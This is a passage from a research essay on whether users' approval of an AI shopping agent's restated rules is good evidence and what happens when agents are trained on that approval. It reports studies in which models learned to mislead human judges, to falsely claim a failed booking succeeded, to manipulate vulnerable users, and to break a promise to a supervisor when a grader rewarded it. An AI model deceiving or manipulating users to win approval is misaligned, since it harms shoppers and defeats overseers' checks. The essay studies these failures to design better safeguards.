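In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the swap at the time in 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Counting every sign of detection, including those that emerged in interviews afterwards, people noticed at most 26% of the swaps. Some people justified their choice with features that only the wrong face had. On average, explanations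 of swapped choices were as detailed and confident as explanations of real ones.

The effect extends to opinions. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) secretly reversed people's answers on a survey about moral questions. Most participants (69%) missed at least one of two reversals, and people often argued for the opposite of what they had said moments before. In the experiment closest to an AI setting, *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people compare pairs of AI-written answers. On 200 occasions, the next page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had selected, and they detected 9% of these swaps.

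Other experiments have found higher detection rates. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, people detected 34% of swaps between neutral faces and 18% of swaps between sad ones. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, people detected 40.5% of 264 changes to their own ratings. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, the adolescents' detection rate was about 10% at the time and about 56% when the researchers asked afterwards.

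That last gap suggests that some people notice a swap and say nothing. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 41 people, who each chose between photographs and received the wrong one eight times. They reported 56% of the swaps immediately. After being told about the trick, they correctly identified 84%, including most of those they hadn't reported. Their pupils had also widened at unreported swaps. Of the ten people who reported no swaps, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Others blamed themselves for pressing the wrong key.

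Johansson had told the British Psychological Society that interviews ruled out the possibility that participants in the 2005 study had noticed the swaps but were reluctant to say so. Both accounts could be right, because the two experiments differed. Grassi's participants saw more swaps and had five seconds to look at each before explaining their choice. They also became more willing to object as the swaps continued. Only ten of the 41 reported the first swap when it happened, although 31 identified it later.

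Two further results suggest that people can stay silent without being convinced. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, found that people in Argentina were less confident in political answers the researchers had altered, even when they didn't notice the change. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, found that people reported more mismatches when the experimenter seemed unreliable.

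The 87% figure doesn't predict how often users will approve wrong restatements. The experimenters deceived unsuspecting participants and never asked them to check, while an honest agent openly invites correction. The choices also mattered little to the participants. On the other hand, the participants had just made a definite choice, which a user with no settled idea of "ethical" has not.

The experiments weaken the case for asking users why they approve, because someone who gives a fluent reason for wanting at least 4.3 stars may have made it up on the spot. The experiments also suggest that users who spot something odd may assume the mistake is their own. An agent could make it easier to object by adding "I had to guess this part, and I may have it wrong." Marchant's result gives some support to that wording, though the study didn't involve an AI agent.

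### What approval is still good for

Asking users to approve a rule can prevent a great deal of harm even when their approval is poor evidence that the rule is right. Suppose that, of the 20 distorted rules in the earlier example, four contain gross errors, such as a tumble dryer in place of a washing machine, and 16 contain subtle ones, such as stars in place of repairs. If users reject all the gross errors and approve all the subtle ones, they still approve 80% of the distorted rules, as before. If a gross error costs 550 euros and a subtle one costs 90, their checks prevent 2,200 of the 3,640 euros of expected losses, even if they don't understand the whole rule.

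He and colleagues found some evidence of this benefit. Letting people edit the plan for the currency exchanges raised the success rate from zero to between 10% and 13%. On a trip-planning task, the plan was sound, but the agent often chose an itinerary that broke the user's requirements. Letting people correct the agent as it worked raised success from about 5% to 23%. Most of the errors still went uncorrected. Editing also lowered success on the alarm task from about 92% to 78%, because some people introduced errors into a correct plan.

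Approval also records who agreed to what, as signed mandates do for payments, even if the user barely read the text. The record is a weaker basis for blaming the user when the text didn't let them foresee the consequences. A person who approved "at least 4.3 stars" accepted responsibility for choosing a product by its star rating, but it would be hard to justify holding them responsible for a 22% repair rate that the agent never mentioned.

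### Better ways to ask

The prediction test can be part of the approval. After stating its rule, the agent could ask one or two questions:

> If machines A and B sold out, what do you think I would buy: C, D or nothing?

Someone guessing among three answers gets two such questions right only 11% of the time. If the user gets one wrong, the agent should show what it would do and ask whether the user wants that. Huang and colleagues used predictions to measure how well people understood a simulated car, so the method can measure understanding. Its effect on the rules shoppers end up with is untested, and few people would answer these questions for a small purchase like detergent.

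Planted errors measure the user's attention more directly. The agent occasionally shows a rule with a deliberate mistake, records whether the user objects, and then reveals the mistake. Anthropic did much the same with paid testers in its experiment with dangerous commands. A developer can estimate *a_d* from the results across many users. If they approve 50 of 100 planted errors, the estimate is 50%, give or take about ten points. The developer would need to repeat the measurement after retraining the agent, since training can shape its messages to win approval.

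Planted errors might also keep people alert. Johansson and colleagues observed that people who detect one swap become suspicious and put more effort into checking. In the first experiment by Grassi and colleagues, the odds of reporting a swap nearly doubled with each new swap. But suspicion takes time and could make people dislike the agent. The planted errors must also resemble real ones, because a user who catches a wrong price limit of 5,500 euros may still overlook a wrong star rating. And code has to prevent the agent from ever acting on a planted rule.

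The best-supported remedy is to ask users to choose between alternatives instead of approving one. The students in Barnaby and colleagues' study did well at picking from described behaviours. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared preferences that people wrote as prompts with preferences inferred from their choices. As few as two choices predicted as well as a prompt, largely because people struggled to put their preferences into words. Participants also misjudged the two methods and often picked the less accurate one, which is another reason not to rely on a user's confidence.

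Asking users to choose between two rules also makes inattention less misleading. Suppose half of users read carefully and always recognise the right rule, and the other half don't read at all. If the agent shows one rule and asks for a "yes", the inattentive users approve everything, and approval lowers the chance that the rule is wrong from 20% to 11%. Suppose instead that the agent shows its rule next to an alternative, in random order, and one of the two is always right. The inattentive users then pick at random. When a user picks the agent's rule, the chance that it is wrong falls to 8%. When a user picks the alternative, the chance that the agent's rule is wrong rises to 43%, so the agent needs to ask something else before it changes the rule.

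The agent shouldn't reveal which rule it favours. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research showing that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. They propose deliberately adding friction to make people stop and think, but this proposal hasn't itself been tested. For the washing machine, the friction could be as small as listing "judge by star ratings" and "judge by repair rates" in random order, with neither box ticked.

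## What happens when agents are trained to win approval

Replies to confirmation messages give the developer feedback without extra work, because the user either accepts the agent's rule or objects to it. Developers may want to train the agent on those replies using reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many outputs, each output receives a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. If a "yes" gets a reward of 1 and any other reply gets 0, the agent should learn to get more of its rules approved.

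An agent could win approval by getting better at working out what people mean by "reliable". It could also choose rules that people accept readily. A star rating is familiar, but people may ask where the figures behind a limit on repair rates come from. They may also accept "any certificate" more readily than "factory certificate only" because it keeps cheaper machines eligible. Or the agent could keep its rule and describe it in a way that hides what the user would object to. Training can produce any of these behaviours without anyone intending it, because it reinforces whatever gets a "yes".

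### Why approval doesn't separate these routes

Let *a(m, S)* be the probability that a user approves the rule *S* after reading the message *m*. The agent's expected reward is the average of this probability over all the rules and messages it produces:

*J* = E[*a(m, S)*]

The user's meaning doesn't appear in the formula. It affects the reward only if users reject rules that depart from it. If *q* is the share of rules that match the user's meaning, and users approve a share *a_f* of those faithful rules and *a_d* of the distorted ones, then

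*J* = *q* *a_f* + (1 − *q*) *a_d*

With the figures from the earlier approval calculation (*q* = 80%, *a_f* = 95%, *a_d* = 80%), the approval rate is 92%. It would rise to 95% if the agent learned to understand every user perfectly. It would also rise to 95% if the agent understood users no better but wrote messages that got 95% of its distorted rules approved. In that case, 20% of the approved rules would be distorted, compared with none if the agent understood every user perfectly.

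The formula also shows that approval can be a weak reward for understanding the user. Raising *q* by one percentage point raises the approval rate by *a_f* − *a_d* points, which is only 0.15 here. The gain would be 0.95 points if users rejected every distorted rule, and zero if they approved faithful and distorted rules equally often. Better wording may also be easier to learn than better understanding, because one reassuring phrase can work on many people, while the meaning of "ethical" varies from user to user.

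### A toy selection model

A toy model with invented numbers shows how quickly vague messages could spread. Suppose an agent writes two styles of message. Plain ones name the measure and its limits, and users approve 70% of them. Vague ones, such as "well-reviewed machines from certified makers", win approval 95% of the time. At the start, 10% of messages are vague. In each round of training, each style grows in proportion to its approvals, so if *x* is the vague share in one round, the share in the next is

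*x′* = 0.95*x* / [0.95*x* + 0.70(1 − *x*)]

Each round therefore multiplies the odds of a vague message by 0.95/0.70, or about 1.36.

Suppose 30% of the agent's rules are distorted and training never changes that share. With plain messages, users can approve every faithful rule and reject every distorted one, but with vague messages they approve both kinds equally often.

| Round | Vague messages | Approval rate | Approved rules that are distorted |
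|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 73% | 4% |
| 5 | 34% | 78% | 12% |
| 10 | 70% | 88% | 23% |
| 20 | 98% | 95% | 30% |

The agent understands users no better in round 20 than at the start, even though its approval rate improves steadily.

The starting share of vague messages also matters. If it is only 1%, the share after ten rounds is about 18%, and it takes roughly eight more rounds to reach 70%. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* uses a similar simplification to illustrate "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which a model's habits before reinforcement learning affect which habits take over. A developer could delay the problem by first teaching the agent to write plainly, but in this simplified model the vague style still takes over eventually.

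Real training is messier, since a model has many styles and can invent new ones. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, replaces this sort of reasoning with measurement. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The developer of a shopping agent would benefit from knowing whether vague messages spread because they hide problems or because users like short messages. In the second case, the developer could fix the problem by rewarding plain messages that are equally short.

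### Learning to convince people

Several studies have trained models on approval or a close substitute. None of them trained an agent to get its criteria approved, so they are indirect evidence about confirmation messages.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used real people as judges. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, rewarding work that resembled what people approve rather than work that was correct. The reward for answers came from a model trained on human judgements. A pilot study had found that people usually checked code with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests in the dataset.

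Afterwards, 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. They earned more for judging correctly.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong work approved before training | Wrong work approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of the same task | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences between chatbots | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
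| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The judges made more mistakes on programs from the trained model, even though they spent slightly longer on them.

The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model's faulty code became harder to read, so the students relied on their own tests, which the code often passed. A restatement of the user's criteria could go wrong in a similar way if training taught the agent to describe everything fluently except the star rating.

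If 20% of rules were distorted, and users approved 95% of the faithful rules and approved distorted ones at the rates in the first row, the distorted share of approved rules would rise from about 10% to 15%. But those rates may not apply to shoppers, who would be judging their own criteria rather than checking a stranger's answer. The models also had about seven billion parameters, which makes them far smaller than today's best.

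In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback from simulated users. One chatbot tried to book travel with a tool that the user couldn't see, and the tool returned an error. Users tended to react badly when the chatbot admitted this, so training taught it to claim that the booking had succeeded, to question whether the trip was a good idea, or to carry on as if it had never tried to book. A shopping agent's user can't see how the agent selects products either.

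Williams and colleagues then had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The booking chatbot no longer learned to lie that bookings had succeeded. Instead, it learned to steer people away from booking, which the filter was less likely to catch.

In therapy-like conversations, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour. It learned to encourage such behaviour in those users and to behave properly with the others. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language found no difference between it and the original model. A shopping agent could likewise learn to write precisely to people who check its rules and vaguely to people who don't, so its messages would look acceptable on average.

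The chatbot's written reasoning did little to reveal the problem, because the chatbot nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. An agent that had learned to write vaguely might similarly say it was sparing people the details. Language models played all the users, and the researchers chose situations where they expected trouble, so the results show that this can happen but not how often.

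### When a model tries to please its grader

An agent can pick up a vague style without knowing anything about rewards. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-hacking, in which a model earns a high reward through actions its designers didn't intend, from reward-seeking, in which it reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts accordingly. A boat in a computer game was reward-hacking when it learned to spin in circles for points, though it had no concept of reward. The vague messages in the toy model could spread in the same way.

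Reward-seeking is harder to detect, because a reward-seeking agent could write plain messages when it expects someone to check them and vague ones otherwise. It behaves like an honest agent unless it sees a chance to win false approval, meaning approval of a rule the user would have rejected after seeing its consequences.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell the two apart. A grader here is the automated process that scores a model's outputs.

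1. They wrote thousands of documents describing a world in which the grader prefers one behaviour and another authority, such as users or the company's leadership, prefers the opposite.
2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared how often each showed the behaviour.

If *R*(*G*: *f*, *D*: not *f*) is how often the model shows behaviour *f* when it believes that the grader *G* wants it and the other authority *D* doesn't, the gap is

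*R*(*G*: *f*, *D*: not *f*) − *R*(*G*: not *f*, *D*: *f*)

A large positive gap means the model sides with the grader.

The researchers applied this to four stages of a capabilities-focused training run for OpenAI's o3 that left out safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish the job. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task and leadership valued honesty, and 24% of the time when it believed the reverse. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

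Across 14 coding evaluations, the grader's influence on the model's coding style also grew during training. How the model weighed the other authorities against each other changed comparatively little, so it hadn't simply become more responsive to anyone's preferences. The increase was clear in two of the four main evaluations, and results were mixed in the other two.

The researchers also tested the method on models they had trained to please a known authority. The method usually identified the right authority, but it was least reliable for the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four evaluations. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training of that model. The less reliable result matters here because the user would be the grader for a shopping agent trained on approval.

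The tendency doesn't appear in every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried and failed to reproduce the result with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. One possible reason models differ is the variety of their training. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more diverse reinforcement learning favours reward-seeking, even if it is rare at first. An agent that practises only on washing machines can win approval with a few pleasing phrases, but one that practises on flights, insurance and groceries may do better with a general strategy of working out what each user will approve.

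### The case for using approval anyway

Whether a user approves is still useful information. A user who replies "No, I mean repairs, not reviews" has told the agent what to change. A developer who ignored all such replies would lose one of the few sources of evidence about what real customers want.

The toy model also counts a "no" as a failure, though the agent may use it to correct its rule. Suppose the agent revises its rule after a "no" and asks again, and users approve 70% of the second attempts. If the developer bases the reward on the user's final answer instead of the first, plain messages end in approval 91% of the time and vague ones 98.5%. The share of vague messages then grows from 10% to only about 20% in ten rounds.

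Vague messages may also lead to complaints and returns, and the developer can penalise those. In the toy model, 28.5 of every 100 vague messages win approval for a distorted rule. If *n* is the chance that the user later complains about such a rule, and each complaint cancels *c* approvals, vague messages lose their advantage when

0.95 − 0.285 × *n* × *c* < 0.70

so *n* × *c* has to exceed about 0.88. If the distorted rule leads to a machine in the wrong colour and 95% of users complain, cancelling a single approval is enough. If it leads to a machine with a high repair rate and only 5% of users notice in time, each complaint has to cancel about 18 approvals. Complaints can therefore stop the agent from hiding obvious mistakes, but they do much less about the star rating.

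Not every developer trains on users' approval. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on tasks that include software engineering, mathematics, competitive coding and web search. The developer ran more than 100 million attempts over four weeks. Software can check many results on such tasks, such as whether code passes its tests, so nobody has to approve each one.

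Shopping assistants may be different. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) wrote in *RLHS* that, to their knowledge, developers of advisory chatbots such as Amazon's Rufus used customers' feedback on the conversation, not on how the purchase turned out. This account is second-hand, and Rufus has since changed. Williams and colleagues noted that such feedback appeals to companies because it is free, fits their interest in keeping customers satisfied, and promises more personal service.

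### Rewarding satisfaction in hindsight

Liang and colleagues proposed asking users for feedback after they have seen the consequences of their decision. Real consequences could take years to appear, so the method simulates them. A simulated user talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy. Another model, called a world model, simulates the outcome, such as whether the television has the resolution the user wanted. An evaluator then uses that outcome to rate the chatbot.

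The reason this should help fits into two lines. Let *u(s)* be the user's satisfaction if the facts turn out to be *s*.

Immediate feedback: E[*u(s)*], with *s* drawn from what the user believes after the conversation

Hindsight feedback: E[*u(s)*], with *s* drawn from the world model

The chatbot can get better immediate feedback by making the user too optimistic. It can't change the simulated outcome that way if the developer keeps the conversation out of the world model's input. The chatbot can still influence what the user buys, but it gains nothing from hiding a flaw that the simulation will reveal.

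Liang and colleagues trained one shopping chatbot on immediate feedback and another on hindsight feedback, both from a language model. They then tested the chatbots on 200 people. Each participant had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot about products whose features they couldn't see. After deciding whether to buy, participants rated the chatbot. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again.

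| Average result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the purchase (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The value score is −1 for a product that fails the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. By this score, people advised by the first chatbot would have been better off buying nothing, although they were just as satisfied at the time. Their early ratings did not correlate significantly with the value of what they bought, whereas ratings of the hindsight-trained chatbot did.

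This study comes closest of these to the washing-machine case. It shows that approval-like feedback can make shopping advice worse and that a different reward can prevent much of the damage. But the researchers supplied clear-cut requirements. In a simulation, they can check whether a television has 8K resolution much more easily than whether a parent company's certificate makes a washing machine "ethical".

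The simulation must also cover a long enough period and use the right facts. Over one month, machine A would look like a bargain. Even over five years, 78% of its simulated owners would have no repairs, compared with 91% of machine B's. To reveal the difference, the developer would need to simulate many owners or show evaluators the repair rates directly. If the world model predicts breakdowns from star ratings, hindsight feedback will reward the agent for relying on those ratings, the proxy it is supposed to expose.

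### Changing who writes the message

A developer can also have fixed code write the confirmation message by filling in a template from the rule, as in the best kind of restatement. The agent then can't learn to win approval through smoother wording, because the reward depends only on the rule. But it can still learn to prefer rules that look good in the template. For example, "average rating: at least 4.3" may win approval more easily than a rule based on an unfamiliar repair survey.

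A separate language model could write the message instead, but it shouldn't be trained on approval either. The developer could reward it when readers use the message to predict correctly which machine the rule will choose from new sets. "Well-reviewed machines from certified makers" would score badly because readers couldn't tell where the cut-offs were. This reward encourages informative messages, but the rule could still be wrong, since readers can predict a star-rating rule perfectly. If a language model replaces the readers, it may also predict correctly from messages that would confuse a shopper.

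### Keeping approval out of the reward

Another option is to train the agent on invented shoppers whose preferences the developer already knows. The agent earns its reward when its rule picks the machines the shopper would accept, whether or not anyone says "yes" to the message. Wen and colleagues did the equivalent for their tasks by rewarding correct work. Their models did improve at the tasks, and misled people far less often when they were wrong.

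This depends on how well the invented shoppers represent real ones. An invented shopper with a fixed 10% limit on repairs can teach the agent to ask about repairs, but not to help someone who has never thought about them.

Approval can also shape an agent indirectly. In Wen and colleagues' second version of the question task, the reward came from people's general preferences between chatbots, not from judgements of that task, but the model still became better at defending wrong answers. An agent built on a model trained this way may already tend to write persuasively. The company can also select for approval without training, by testing two message styles on its customers and keeping the one that gets more approvals.

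### Auditing with planted distortions

Planted errors are most useful during training when the developer repeats the test. If people approve 50% of planted distortions before a round of training and 65% after it, the messages have probably become more persuasive. The developer would need about 170 people for each version of the agent to detect that change reliably, based on the earlier sample-size estimate. The agent has to write the messages about the planted rules itself, or the audit will measure someone else's wording.

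The audit could also supply the training reward. With paid testers and equal numbers of faithful and distorted rules, the agent would earn a point whenever a tester said "yes" to a faithful rule or "no" to a distorted one. In the toy model, a vague message would score 50% on average and a plain message 100%, so training would favour plain messages. None of these studies tested this design, and a reward-seeking agent that recognised the audit might write plainly for testers and vaguely for customers. Using real product pages and ordinary requests would make the audit harder to recognise. Testers should also include people in a hurry, because an agent that targets inattentive users could pass an audit by careful ones.

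Planted distortions should resemble the mistakes that training produces. Wen and colleagues tried an automatic detector that works almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code. The detector did little better than guessing on their own model, which had learned to mislead people through ordinary training. The developer of a shopping agent could collect rules that users had approved and later regretted, and plant those.
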